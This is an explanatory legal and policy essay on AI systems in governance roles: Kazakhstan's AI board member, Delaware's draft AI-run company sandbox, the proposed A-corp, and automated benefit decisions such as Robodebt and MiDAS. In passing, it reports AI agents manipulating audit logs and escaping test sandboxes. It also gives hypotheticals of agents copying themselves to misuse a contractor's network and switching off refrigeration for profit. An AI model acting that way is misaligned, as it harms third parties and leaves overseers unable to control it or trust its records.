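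Calling the AI board member "independent" is an overstatement, because Kazakhstan's Ministry of Artificial Intelligence owns the underlying model and the system runs on the computers of Kazakhtelecom, one of Samruk-Kazyna's companies. The fund's *Board of Directors* lists eight members, including four independent directors, all of them human.

### When one vote in eight changes a result

The board consists of seven humans and SKAI. Suppose that all eight members cast one vote each and that a proposal needs more votes for than against to pass.

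| Vote of the seven humans | SKAI votes for | SKAI votes against |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5 in favour | Passes | Passes |
| 4 in favour, 3 against | Passes 5–3 | Tie, 4–4 |
| 3 in favour, 4 against | Tie, 4–4 | Fails 3–5 |
| At least 5 against | Fails | Fails |

SKAI's vote can therefore affect the outcome only when the humans split four to three, and then only by producing a tie. If a tied proposal fails, SKAI can block a proposal that four of the seven humans support, but it can't make one pass. If the chair, the prime minister, has a casting vote, SKAI changes the result only when it sides with him against four other humans, which turns his loss into a win.

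SKAI's vote carried more weight when the board had only six human members, as it did until 20 December 2025 and again for a month in spring 2026, after the government removed one director and before it elected another. If the six split three to three, SKAI's vote decides the matter, even against the prime minister. The same can happen on the full board when one human doesn't vote. Yerbolat Dossayev, who joined in December, took part in none of the year's three remaining meetings.

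SKAI has no chance to use this power because the board agrees on practically everything, and SKAI's vote is not known to have changed a result. The government could also reverse many decisions it disliked. Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies, published on the legal database Adilet, lets shareholders cancel a board's decisions on a company's internal business unless the company's charter provides otherwise.

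SKAI's opinions could matter more than its vote, because they might sway several directors at once if directors read them before voting. A director who always defers to SKAI has in practice delegated their decisions to it. The fund wants to use AI far more widely. Nurlan Zhakupov, then its head, told the government in January 2026 that AI would be involved in 70% of management decisions within two years, according to Kazakhstan Today's *Самұрық-Қазына" АҚ бірыңғай корпоративтік ЖИ экожүйесін дамытуда*.

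### A director the law does not allow

Kazakh company law does not appear to allow SKAI to be a director. QAMS, an association of minority shareholders, asked the financial markets regulator about the appointment and published the reply in January 2026. The regulator cited Article 54 of the joint-stock companies law, under which only a natural person may sit on a board. TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО* reported that the regulator also said the rule is mandatory and has no exception for state-owned companies. The regulator wrote that an independent director must also have professional judgment and bear personal and fiduciary responsibility.

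The fund kept SKAI on the board anyway. In April 2026 the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange reported that the board had seven members, and its *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026) reported eight after a new director joined. Both totals are correct only if they include SKAI.

The rule cited in the regulator's letter is hard to dispute, although the letter is not a court judgment. If SKAI is not a director, its votes presumably have no legal effect. That would not change a decision that every human director supported, so the fund can ignore the regulator at little risk as long as SKAI votes with everyone else. The risk would become serious the first time SKAI's vote changed a result, because the losing side could then challenge the decision.

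### An adviser and a candidate

In June 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of its cabinet from January 2026. This title accurately describes the system's power. An adviser has no vote, so the human ministers keep their legal authority, although they may come to depend on the advice.

Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, in 2024, promising to let a chatbot called VIC make the decisions while he carried out the duties that required a human. He lost in the August primary. If he had won, VIC would have run the city without an office or legal authority. This is the reverse of Albania's arrangement, in which Diella has the office but so far has no tenders to decide. VIC's role would also have depended on Miller keeping his word, because he could have overruled any answer he disliked and voters would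 have had no obvious way to enforce his promise.

### Who gains from the title

Rama has gained the most from Diella's title. It brought his anti-corruption promise worldwide attention while Albania was trying to satisfy the European Union about its procurement. It also gave him a cabinet member that, unlike a human minister, cannot refuse an instruction, resign in protest or build a political following. If the software one day chooses the winners of public contracts, the title will make it easier to blame Diella for a bad award, at least until a court rules on who is responsible.

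Samruk-Kazyna gained a reputation for innovation while President Tokayev was pressing it to reform. Fergana News asked at the outset whether the AI's appointment would help the fund or was "simply a publicity stunt". The AI's board seat has not satisfied Tokayev. Kemelova (2026) reports in *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* that he was again calling for major reform when Kassymbek took over the fund.

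The public has gained much less from either title. Albanians did get a specific promise about tenders, which journalists and the opposition have used to hold Rama to account. Honest bidders would gain more from the manual checks he promised in November, provided they can see how the system scored each bid and a human reviewer can overturn the award.

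## Companies managed by an AI agent: the Delaware proposal

Kazakh law and Delaware's corporation statute both allow only humans to sit on a company's board. A limited liability company, or LLC, is not subject to that rule because it does not need a board. Its owners, called members, decide how to run it in a private contract, the operating agreement, and many American states allow almost any arrangement.

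### Companies without members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in the mid-2010s that this freedom could leave software in charge of a company with no humans in it. A person forms an LLC as its only member, adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a particular program decides, and then resigns. Statutes commonly dissolve an LLC after about 90 days without members, but Bayern argued that in some states the operating agreement can override that rule. The program would then control a legal person that could own property, make contracts and sue, without becoming a legal person itself.

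No court has tested the argument, and a judge might well refuse to read a statute about a company's owners as allowing a company that has none. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki called for a ban on such companies because, as Arbel, Goldstein and Salib summarise the reasoning in *How to Count AIs* (2026), they would mostly be useful for crime. A program that runs a fraudulent business cannot be sent to prison as a human could. LoPucki also doubted that any one government could enforce a ban, since a company can move its registration to wherever the rules are weakest.

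An article on Technical.ly argued the opposite, that an LLC run by an AI system would have to obey the law like any other and that courts could order it to pay damages. This is reassuring only if the company keeps assets where a court can reach them, which a fraudster would avoid.

There is no reliable record of anyone carrying out Bayern's whole plan. A case would be easy to miss, because many states don't require an LLC to disclose its owners.

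An AI agent called Luna runs Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco, under an arrangement that doesn't depend on Bayern's argument. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reports that the shop opened in April 2026 as an experiment in how much of a retail business AI can manage. Luna decides what to stock and what to charge, hires the staff and posts monthly updates on the shop's blog. But Luna is not a legal person, so a human or a company must employ the staff and hold the lease, presumably Andon Labs, the start-up behind the experiment. A customer who slipped on a wet floor would sue the person or company operating the shop, just as a dealer would seek payment for the oven from Maria Costa.

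Luna runs a shop without any new kind of company, so Delaware has to explain what its proposal would add.

### What the draft would create

Delaware's AI Commission set up a subcommittee in 2025 to work on rules for testing AI agents in business. The result is a draft bill dated 2 June 2026, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026). Chapter 80 of the draft creates a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which chosen firms get exemptions from some rules for a limited time. Chapter 81 sets the rules for a new type of entity, the artificial intelligence company, or AIC.

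An AIC has exactly one owner, called its member. Chapter 81 would let a human be the member, but chapter 80 allows only companies and other entities organised in Delaware, so during the trial each AIC would belong to another business. An AIC may not own another AIC, and an AIC that loses its member must dissolve. An AIC therefore could not use Bayern's route.

The member appoints an AI agent as manager to run the business "without routine human supervision or intervention". Under the draft, the manager is legally an agent of the company. The statute would give the AI agent this status, which software can't acquire by consenting. It would not make the AI agent a legal person, and several other states have expressly ruled out legal personhood for AI. The company would own the assets, and only the member could sue to enforce the company's rights, although WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* described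 the AI agent as able to own assets and file lawsuits.

The member keeps more power than the phrase "AI-run company" suggests. It can change the AI agent's training and abilities, take out profits within limits, and dissolve the company at any time. If the company loses its AI agent, the member must run the business itself and appoint a replacement within 30 days. The AI agent would formally be responsible for daily decisions, but how many it actually made would depend on how closely the member watched and how often the member stepped in.

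Much of the law depends on what somebody knew or intended, which is a problem when no human made the decision. Under the draft, a court would presume that the AI agent and the company know any fact that the agent holds or can derive from its structure, abilities and training. It would also presume that the agent intended the foreseeable consequences of its acts. Both presumptions favour people who sue the company, and the first could cover a very wide range of facts, since a model trained on much of the internet can derive a great deal. Fasken considers it uncertain how the presumptions would work in practice.

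### Logs and guardrails

The AI agent must document each of its actions in a signed record, and the member must keep the trial's records for at least two years after leaving the sandbox. The draft of 2 June does not require each AIC's software to contain encoded limits and check every proposed action against them, though Fasken describes such a requirement. It also does not require a lawyer to review the logs, although State Representative Krista Griffith, who sits on the subcommittee, gave that as one of its protections in Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026).

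Both features resemble the compliance system of Norm Ai, the company that John Nay runs. The Innovation Attorney, in *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*, explains that Norm Ai's staff encode the limits of an AI agent's authority before anyone deploys it. A second AI system then checks each action against those limits, and attorneys review important transactions. The current text leaves such conditions to the discretion of Delaware's officials, who could impose them when they admit an applicant or write them into a later draft.

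A more basic weakness is that the AI agent writes the log. Fasken points to recent reports of AI agents that manipulated records and audit logs. An inspector would need a second record that the agent could not alter, such as the bank's list of payments, but the draft does not require one.

### Admission and supervision

Ten people would vote on applications: the secretary of state, who chairs the committee; the attorney general; the chief justice; the chair of the AI Commission; four people appointed by the governor; and two appointed by the secretary. The secretary and the six appointees would hold seven of the ten votes. The chief justice's seat is odd because disputes with an AIC would go to the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, whose decisions are appealed to the chief justice's own court.

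An applicant must describe its plan, the risks to other people and how it would shut down the test. It must also swear that it has the technical ability to switch off its AI agent. It lists the state laws it wants to be exempt from, and the agency that enforces each law can veto the request. Criminal law, consumer protection law and civil damages still apply. The committee normally has 30 days to decide.

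The draft excludes only one line of business, banking. When a reporter asked whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, the bill's main drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, chuckled and said "fair enough", according to Spotlight Delaware. He added that he didn't think a company would do that in the real world.

An AIC could deal only with other businesses and organisations during the trial. Before each dealing it would have to disclose who owns it, that the owner has a liability shield, that the state does not endorse the trial, when the trial ends and where to complain. A business that went ahead after this disclosure would accept the Court of Chancery as the only place to bring a dispute. The disclosure would do little for bystanders, who never agreed to deal with the AIC and may not know it exists.

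The secretary of state, or someone the secretary designates, could inspect an AIC's records, suspend its test immediately and order it to dissolve. Reasonable grounds to believe that the owner is breaking the rules or harming the state's interests would be enough. The owner's only appeal would be to the committee that the secretary chairs. The Court of Chancery could also dissolve an AIC at the request of the secretary, the attorney general or a creditor, for instance because it had too little capital.

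The draft bars judicial review of the committee's decisions, so a competitor who thought an admission unfair could not challenge it in court. Records that participants submit would also be exempt from Delaware's Freedom of Information Act. An injured business could still demand them in a lawsuit, but journalists and neighbours could not request them under the Act.

Each test could last up to 24 months. The sandbox could last up to 30 months and must start within six months of enactment. The Act expires 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extends it. The committee must publish a final report within six months of the last test, but the Act could expire before the report is due. If the sandbox started at the six-month limit and ran for its full 30 months, with a test continuing to the end, the Act and the duty to publish would expire on the day that test ended.

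### A $200,000 company and $5 million of harm

Suppose Harrow Holdings LLC forms Frostline AIC, whose AI agent controls the refrigeration in other companies' warehouses. Harrow puts in $200,000 in cash, and Frostline has no debts. One August night the agent switches off the cooling to save electricity, and $5 million worth of a wholesaler's food spoils.

Whether Harrow has to pay depends heavily on whether Frostline was "adequately capitalized" when the AI agent acted. An AIC must pass all five parts of that test:

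- It can continue as a going concern.
- It has sufficient capital for its business.
- It can pay its debts as they fall due.
- It holds cash, or investments that it can quickly turn into cash, of at least a minimum amount.
- Its assets exceed its liabilities, including contingent ones, by more than the same minimum.

The draft lets the secretary of state set the minimum. If the secretary has set it at $100,000, Frostline passes the last two parts because it has $200,000 in cash and no debts.

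The wholesaler sues Frostline and wins, but it collects at most $200,000, which leaves $4.8 million unpaid. Under the draft's basic rule, a member is not liable for the company's debts merely for being its member, so Harrow owes none of the remainder and the wholesaler or its insurer bears the loss.

The wholesaler's lawyers would probably argue first that the AIC had too little capital. The requirement of "sufficient capital" sets no figure, and $200,000 looks low for a business that can ruin $5 million of food in one night. An adequately capitalised AIC protects its member from liability based on the argument that the company was just the member's instrument or agent. Without adequate capital, Harrow would lose this protection, but the wholesaler would still have to prove the argument.

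The point would be easier to win if Harrow had withdrawn $120,000 in July, because the remaining $80,000 would be below the minimum. A separate rule in the draft requires a member to repay money that it knew it should not have taken. Under that rule, Harrow would repay only about $20,000, because it could lawfully have withdrawn almost $100,000.

Even with enough capital, Harrow would be liable if it had used Frostline for fraud or for a "willful violation of law", which the draft defines to include violations that the violator should have known about. Harrow would also be liable if it let Frostline do business that it knew, or should have known, lay outside the company's stated purpose. For example, the AI agent might have begun trading electricity and switched off the cooling to sell the power at a peak price. If Harrow had seen the trading profits and done nothing, it would have to pay.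 The summary that Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez published in Fortune leaves out this exception.

Harrow could also be liable for its own carelessness. The draft preserves claims under other law that arise from a member's own conduct, so the wholesaler could sue Harrow for installing software it knew was faulty or for ignoring an alarm. This may be the most useful route in practice, because it doesn't depend on Frostline's accounts.

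Another provision might defeat the shield altogether. A member must keep adding capital "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and a creditor may enforce that duty. Once Frostline owes $5 million, it needs more than $5.1 million in assets to pass the test, and it has $200,000. On a literal reading, the wholesaler could force Harrow to put in more than $4.9 million. But the section that contains the shield frees the member from the company's debts "directly or indirectly, by way of contribution or otherwise". A court could hardly give full effect to both provisions. It would probably favor the shield, since Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that the shield is the incentive for joining the sandbox. Even so, a careful investor would not rely on that until the drafters fix the text.

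A judgment against Harrow might still be worth little. Harrow is an LLC, so its owners are also protected from liability for its debts, and it may own nothing except Frostline. An applicant must prove that it is adequately capitalised when it applies, but only the AIC has a continuing duty to remain so.

The Innovation Attorney also questions whether courts in other states would respect the shield when their own residents sue. The wholesaler accepted Delaware's court by doing business with Frostline, but a Pennsylvania family who fell ill after ammonia leaked from the cooling system would not have agreed to that court.

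An ordinary LLC with $200,000 would leave the wholesaler with the same $4.8 million gap, and the AIC is stricter in one respect, since Delaware sets no minimum capital for ordinary LLCs. But an ordinary company usually has a human manager, who is personally liable for careless acts that injure others. Few warehouse managers could pay $4.8 million, but they can lose their jobs and reputations, and most would hesitate before switching off the cooling in August. An AI agent has none of these reasons to be careful unless someone has built in an equivalent.

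Compulsory insurance could fill part of the gap. The draft allows an AIC to buy some liability cover but does not require any, and cover may be hard to find. RSE Magazine's *Delaware : vers des entreprises intégralement gérées par les IA ?* reports that 2,369 insurance filings that exclude generative AI were in force across 49 states by mid-2026.

### Would the new form make AI agents answerable?

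Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that a legal form makes AI agents accountable, because injured people can bring claims against a defined entity that has capital, and because the agent's conduct becomes visible. They think a ban would fail because the activity would move offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure that no court can reach. Patrick Callahan, the subcommittee's chair, said at its June meeting that the investment bank Morgan Stanley was already giving AI agents access to stock trading platforms, Spotlight Delaware reported. He also said that no clear party is held accountable when things go wrong.

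Callahan's example is weaker than it sounds. If Costa's AI agent buys the wrong shares, the tool theory behind American electronic commerce law very probably binds Costa to the trade. The seller can therefore already sue Costa, whose liability is uncapped. If Costa had the agent act through an AIC instead, the seller could generally recover only from the AIC's capital. The claim that AI agents lack a responsible party is stronger where nobody can find the operator, but an operator who wants to stay hidden will not apply for an AIC, because that requires a sworn application to a committee that includes the attorney general.

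The argument that companies would move offshore is stronger, and LoPucki, who wanted a ban, also thought they would move to the least regulated jurisdiction. But Arbel and colleagues reply that governments control things these companies need, including access to American customers and to computing power. A shop in San Francisco also needs premises and staff there, wherever its owner registers the company.

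David Hoffman of the University of Pennsylvania told Bloomberg Law that the proposal "seems like a solution in search of a problem", and worried about "outsourcing liability". Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia told WHYY that Delaware had no overall plan for dealing with the damage AI-run companies might do, and that nobody could tell which businesses the state would admit. The draft sets out a detailed admission procedure, but Bruner is right that it contains almost no limits on risk.

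Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, expects "an overly generous liability shield" without a good policy reason for it, according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an entire business*. He allowed that Delaware might be seeking legal certainty for businesses that already use AI agents. Jenkins (2026) reports in *Alternative Entities* that the law professor Ann Lipton has questioned whether the form would provide the intended protection at all. Either criticism could prove right, depending on how courts apply the draft. The shield would be as generous as Baker expects if they apply it as written, but the protection would largely disappear if they enforce the duty to add capital.

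Patibanda-Sanchez has replied that the state is trying to define who is liable, not to shield anyone from liability. Settling this would help, because uncertainty about liability is expensive for everyone. But the draft does not yet settle it, because it still allows two opposite answers in the Frostline case.

WHYY also asked about AI agents that had escaped from test environments, including a swarm that hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Callahan answered that those environments were technical sandboxes, meaning sealed computer systems, whereas Delaware's sandbox is a set of legal rules. He compared them to a firewall and a fire code. The distinction is correct, but the legal rules are of limited use if the technical controls fail, because they depend on honest records of what the AI agent did and on the owner's ability to switch it off. Norm Ai executives conceded in a background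 paper, which WHYY obtained, that the behaviour of AI agents "may not be fully predictable".

The most persuasive reason for a trial is that legislators would learn how autonomous businesses fail while few of them exist and the other parties have agreed to deal with them. The confidentiality rules reduce this benefit because they limit what anyone outside the committee can learn.

### The A-corp

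Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, two law professors and a philosopher, propose a more ambitious entity, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp. They start from the difficulty of identifying which AI system took an action. In their example, set in 2030, a user accepts an AI agent's offer to speed up their home internet. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in systems from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives because one of these systems had been using a defence contractor's network. Several of the systems no longer exist, and nobody can establish which one decided to use the network.

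Humans would own an A-corp and AI systems would run it. Its owners would have to disclose who they are, and a change of owner would take effect only once it was publicly recorded. The A-corp could act in law only through a secure digital certificate. The owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other AI systems. A supplier who saw a valid certificate would know which company was making the contract and could find its owners. The owners could be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

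This improves on Delaware's draft in one respect. An AIC's public certificate would name its member, but that member may be an LLC with undisclosed owners. A supplier can refuse to deal with an AI agent that has no certificate, but the certificate works less well against harms such as hacking, where the victim never agrees to deal with the agent. Arbel and colleagues also differ from Delaware's plan in thinking that voluntary adoption would be insufficient.

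The second aim is to deter the AI systems themselves. Almost any goal requires money and computing power, so AI systems that control an A-corp have reason to protect its assets. They would share control only with systems that have the same goals, and would avoid acts that could make the A-corp liable for damages. A-corps with poor internal controls would waste their resources and fail. On this theory, the survivors would act coherently and respond to the threat of being sued, whether or not any AI system in them is conscious or cares about the law.

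The theory works less well for companies with few assets. Suppose an A-corp with $200,000 can save $10,000 by taking a risk that has a 1% chance of causing $5 million of harm. The expected harm is $50,000, so it should not take the risk. But the company can lose only the $200,000 it owns, so its expected loss is $2,000. An AI manager that maximizes only the company's assets would take the risk, for an expected gain of $8,000. Human owners with limited liability have the same incentive, though their managers may also fear prison or disgrace.

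If the A-corp had $5 million, its expected loss would be $50,000, so it would leave the cooling on. Deterrence therefore works best when AI-run companies are rich, but the richer they are, the more serious it would be for humans to lose control of their assets.

### Where the bill stands

The people promoting the AIC have interests in its success. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* notes that the official who would run the plan wrote it with the founder of the firm building it. Delaware Public Media found that the state paid Norm Ai $10,000 for consulting in September 2026. Callahan and Allan Kyle, another subcommittee member, are partners in an AI consulting business.

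Delaware also has a financial interest in the proposal. Company taxes and fees bring it more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and Texas and Nevada are competing for the business. Patibanda-Sanchez told a meeting in June that a new kind of entity would be a "huge benefit" to revenues. Each AIC would pay an annual tax of $1,000, so a thousand of them would bring in only $1 million. The money would become significant if the form spread well beyond the trial, and Patibanda-Sanchez has said that the state wants to be able to make the form permanent in law. State Representative Frank Burns, a Democrat, sees the plan as a way to raise money by selling a liability shield, and thinks the shield would encourage companies to use riskier models.

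James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the US House oversight committee, wrote to Governor Matt Meyer on 26 October 2026. Comer was concerned that AICs could protect powerful AI companies and their investors "from responsibility for reckless harmful actions". He also raised the possibility of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to keep competitors out. He asked for all documents on the plan since January 2025, including internal AI chat logs, by 9 November, according to WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency*. Meyer pointed to the congressional election a few days away and said the state would wait for "the political winds" to die down.

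Griffith told Delaware Public Media that the wider AI Commission still had questions and had not sent the draft to the governor or the legislature. On 19 November Quinn reported that no legislator had introduced the draft. The General Assembly returns in January 2027. Because the bill would impose a tax, it needs the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house.

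## Government decisions made by computer

British law has let computers decide social security matters since 1998. Governments make millions of decisions a year about benefits and taxes, and many only require applying a fixed rule to a few figures. Several legislatures have therefore given a computer's output the legal force of an official's decision. These decisions are on the fourth of the five steps because they change people's rights without anyone signing them.

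### Statutes that authorise the computer

Section 2 of the UK's *Social Security Act 1998* lets an officer, or "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible", make decisions on a government minister's behalf under a list of benefit laws. Parliament has kept extending the list, which now includes universal credit, the state pension and the main disability benefit. A contractor's computer may also make any decision that the contractor could make.

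Australia achieves much the same result by attributing a computer's decisions to an official. HWL Ebsworth's *Automated decision making and administrative law* (2021) reproduces section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999. The section allows the Secretary, the civil servant who heads the department, to arrange for computer programs to make any decision the Secretary may make under social security law. The programs must be under the Secretary's control, and the law treats their decisions as the Secretary's own.

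Both provisions are worded clearly enough to override the maxim that delegates may not delegate. Neither distinguishes between adding up a claimant's income and judging whether the claimant had a good reason to miss an appointment. Other rules still apply to the second kind of decision. *Good decision making*, an article in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, warns that a benefits system without human oversight may unlawfully fetter a discretion, which means applying a fixed policy where the law requires someone to consider the individual case.

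Section 35a of Germany's administrative procedure act (text in LexMea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*) allows an authority to issue a fully automated decision only if a specific legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a "margin of appreciation". Discretion is a choice between several lawful outcomes. A margin of appreciation is leeway in judging whether a vague legal condition is met, as when an examiner grades an essay.

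*Germany* (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, 2026) reports only a few uses of section 35a so far, such as bills for the public broadcasting fee and the registration of motor vehicles. The line between decisions with and without discretion is also less clear than it looks. A test such as "prevailing public interest" may leave an official no discretion in the legal sense, because a court can fully review the answer, but it is far harder to program than a fee. Conversely, an office's internal guidelines may bind it so tightly that its apparent discretion leaves it nothing to decide.

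A second German rule gets less attention but may protect people better. An authority that automates a decision must still consider relevant facts that the person has supplied and the automated procedure would miss. Taxpayers can use a special section of the tax return to request that an official review their case.

Some governments want to allow more automation. Bavaria's 2022 law drops the ban on automating discretionary decisions and requires regular checks of the algorithms and a human whom people can contact. A draft published by the Austrian Parliament would introduce fully automated written decisions in general administrative procedure. Section 35a also does not restrict software that only recommends a decision to an official, although Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer warn that officials may then stop using the discretion the law gives them.

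### A letter without a decision

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia had to consider what happens without a provision like section 6A. In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office A$1,156,787.72, including about A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. Ian Celantano, the official handling the request, spoke to both men, typed some details into a computer template and sent the resulting letter without reading it.

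In the letter, the office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, a figure "inclusive of an estimated general interest charge". Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on the last day. In May 2016 the office decided to cancel only a very small part of the interest. Pintarich argued that the office had already decided the matter in the letter, so it had no power to decide it again.

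He lost by two judges to one. The majority accepted that the letter, read naturally, promised to clear the whole debt. But they held that a decision generally needs both a conclusion reached by a mental process and an outward act that makes the conclusion final. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority to cancel so much. The majority thought such a mismatch between an official's intentions and a computer-generated letter was unlikely to happen often.

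Justice Duncan Kerr, who dissented, was sceptical of that prediction. He thought the expectation that a human mind lies behind every decision might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". In his view, an official who has the power to decide and sends out something that looks like a decision has made one. He compared Celantano with an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake and signs it unread. In October 2018 the High Court refused to hear an appeal, according to The Tax Institute (2018).

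Kerr had the better argument. The majority's test let the tax office disown a statement that its own system had sent to someone who relied on it, which Air Canada could not do. Pintarich might have had a better chance with estoppel, which can prevent people from going back on statements that others have relied on, but his lawyers raised it too late.

The ruling could occasionally help people against the state. If an AI drafted a letter refusing someone's application and no official read it, the applicant could argue that nobody had decided the application and demand a proper decision. The applicant would need evidence of what the official was thinking, which Pintarich's opponents had because Celantano testified about it. The argument fails where a statute like section 6A applies, because the program's output then counts as a decision whether or not anyone thought about it.

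### Robodebt

Section 6A determines who legally made a computer's decision, but it can't make a wrong calculation lawful. Australia's scheme to recover overpaid benefits, which began in 2015 and is popularly known as Robodebt, showed this.

The system compared the earnings a person had reported each fortnight to Centrelink, the benefits agency, with the total that employers had reported to the tax office. If they didn't match, Centrelink asked the person to explain the difference, which often meant finding payslips several years old. If the person did not reply or could not find the payslips, the computer spread the employer's figure evenly over the period it covered, which was often the whole year. It then recalculated the benefit for each fortnight and treated any difference as a debt.

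Suppose Ben Tran earned $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of a year, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the second half. Under simplified rules, the full benefit is $500 a fortnight, the first $100 of income each fortnight does not count, and each further dollar reduces the benefit by 50 cents. Tran had no income during the 13 fortnights of his claim, so he correctly received $6,500.

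The tax office's record shows $26,000 for the year. The system divides this evenly over 26 fortnights, which gives $1,000 for each, including those in which Tran earned nothing. An income of $1,000 would reduce his benefit by half of $900, or $450, to $50. The system therefore calculates that he should have received 13 payments of $50, or $650, and that he owes the other $5,850, although he actually owes nothing. Many debts also carried a 10% recovery fee, which would bring the total to $6,435.

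Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. It is least reliable for people with casual or seasonal work, who are also especially likely to need benefits for part of a year. Under Australian law, these benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, so an average alone could not prove a debt. Section 6A did not authorise such debts, because it lets a program make only the decisions that the Secretary may make, and the Secretary had no power to raise a debt from an average alone.

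Before Robodebt, officials sometimes averaged incomes, but staff also checked cases by hand and could get payslips from employers. Under Robodebt, the people accused had to do that work themselves. The number of reviews the agency started rose from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week.

The government had several chances to stop. Lawyers in the social services department had warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that reviews benefit decisions, began to set aside debts calculated by averaging. An appeal would have produced a public ruling, but the government did not appeal and kept sending out debts. In all it raised about $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against some 433,000 people.

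In November 2019, the Australian government conceded in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato that a debt based on income averaging was invalid, and it stopped relying on averages alone. In May 2020, it promised to refund about $721 million. In 2021, a court approved a class action settlement that added $112 million in compensation.

A royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, reported on Robodebt in July 2023. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She heard from the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives after the agency pursued them for debts. Much of the report concerns ministers and officials who ignored or concealed legal advice. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that the commission also recommended a consistent legal framework for automated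 decisions, with clear ways to seek review.

The evidence the commission heard also strengthened the claimants' case in court. According to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026), the government agreed in September 2025 to pay a further $475 million to settle a second round of the class action, and Parliament passed a bill a year later to ease the payments.

### Michigan's fraud findings

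Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake and imposed higher penalties. In October 2013 it began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which cost about $47 million. MiDAS compared claimants' weekly earnings reports with employers' quarterly wage reports. It could spread a quarter's wages over the whole quarter, so a person who worked in January and claimed benefits in March could appear to have hidden income.

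MiDAS then went further than Robodebt and accused people of fraud, which requires an intention to deceive. It sent a questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether the person had intentionally given false information. People had ten days to answer. Many never saw the questions because the agency had posted them to online accounts that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended. If someone didn't reply, the system could automatically find that they had committed fraud, treating the missing reply as evidence of intent.

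The penalty was four times the supposed overpayment, on top of repayment and interest, so someone accused of taking $1,000 owed at least $5,000. The agency collected by seizing wages and tax refunds.

The agency stopped making findings by computer alone in 2015, after claimants had sued in federal court, and it then reviewed the old cases. Of 40,195 fraud findings that MiDAS had made by itself, 85% were wrong, so the agency had falsely accused about 34,000 people. Of another 22,589 findings in which a human had played some part, 44% were wrong, which is still a terrible error rate. It is about half the rate for MiDAS alone, but the two groups of cases may have differed in ways other than human involvement.

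Michigan's legislature changed the law in 2016 so that the agency may no longer find fraud solely because a computer has identified a discrepancy. An employee must examine the facts and independently decide that the person acted deliberately. Grant Bauserman and others had sued the agency for damages in 2015. The state argued first that they had sued too late, and then that they could not claim damages from it at all. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected the second argument in July 2022, by four votes to three. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that autumn, seven years after the suit began.

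### What carries over to current AI

Robodebt and MiDAS followed fixed rules and were not AI in the current sense. The rules were simple enough that a clerk with a calculator could have reproduced the debts. A modern AI model instructed to average everyone's income would have raised the same debts.

AI systems can make correlated errors, repeating the same mistake in many cases because one system decides them all. A careless official can harm one person with a mistake, whereas Michigan's rule produced tens of thousands of false accusations in about two years. Like any system, an AI system can also be set up to treat a missing reply as an admission. Both governments stood to collect money from the errors and were slow to look for them, and governments that use AI could face the same temptation.

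AI would make some of these problems easier to avoid. A current model could detect from Tran's bank statements that his wages stopped in December and flag that he might have lost his job. This would help an agency that wanted accurate decisions, but it would make little difference if the agency had decided to ignore its lawyers.

Using a language model could also make mistakes harder to repair. Once Australia admitted that averaging was unlawful, it could search its records for every debt that relied on an average. If a language model had judged from each person's letters whether they meant to deceive, there would be no single faulty rule to search for. Two people in the same situation might have received different answers because they worded their letters differently, so the government might have to reopen every file.

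### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

In 2025 a language model helped select United States government grants for cancellation, though no statute authorised this. The grants came from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds historians, museums and other cultural work. The government ended more than 1,400 of them at once that April. Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting group then led by Elon Musk, had searched the Biden administration's grants for links to subjects such as "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI).

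Evidence in the lawsuit that followed showed how DOGE staff chose which grants to cancel. Justin Fox of DOGE gave ChatGPT short descriptions of the grants and asked whether each related "at all" to DEI. The answer had to begin with yes or no and be under 120 characters. The prompt did not define DEI, and a model given only a summary and limited to a sentence or so can't take much into account. Fox and a colleague, Nate Cavanaugh, drew up the list of grants to cancel. The termination letters carried the name of Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, who had told the DOGE staff that the decision was theirs.

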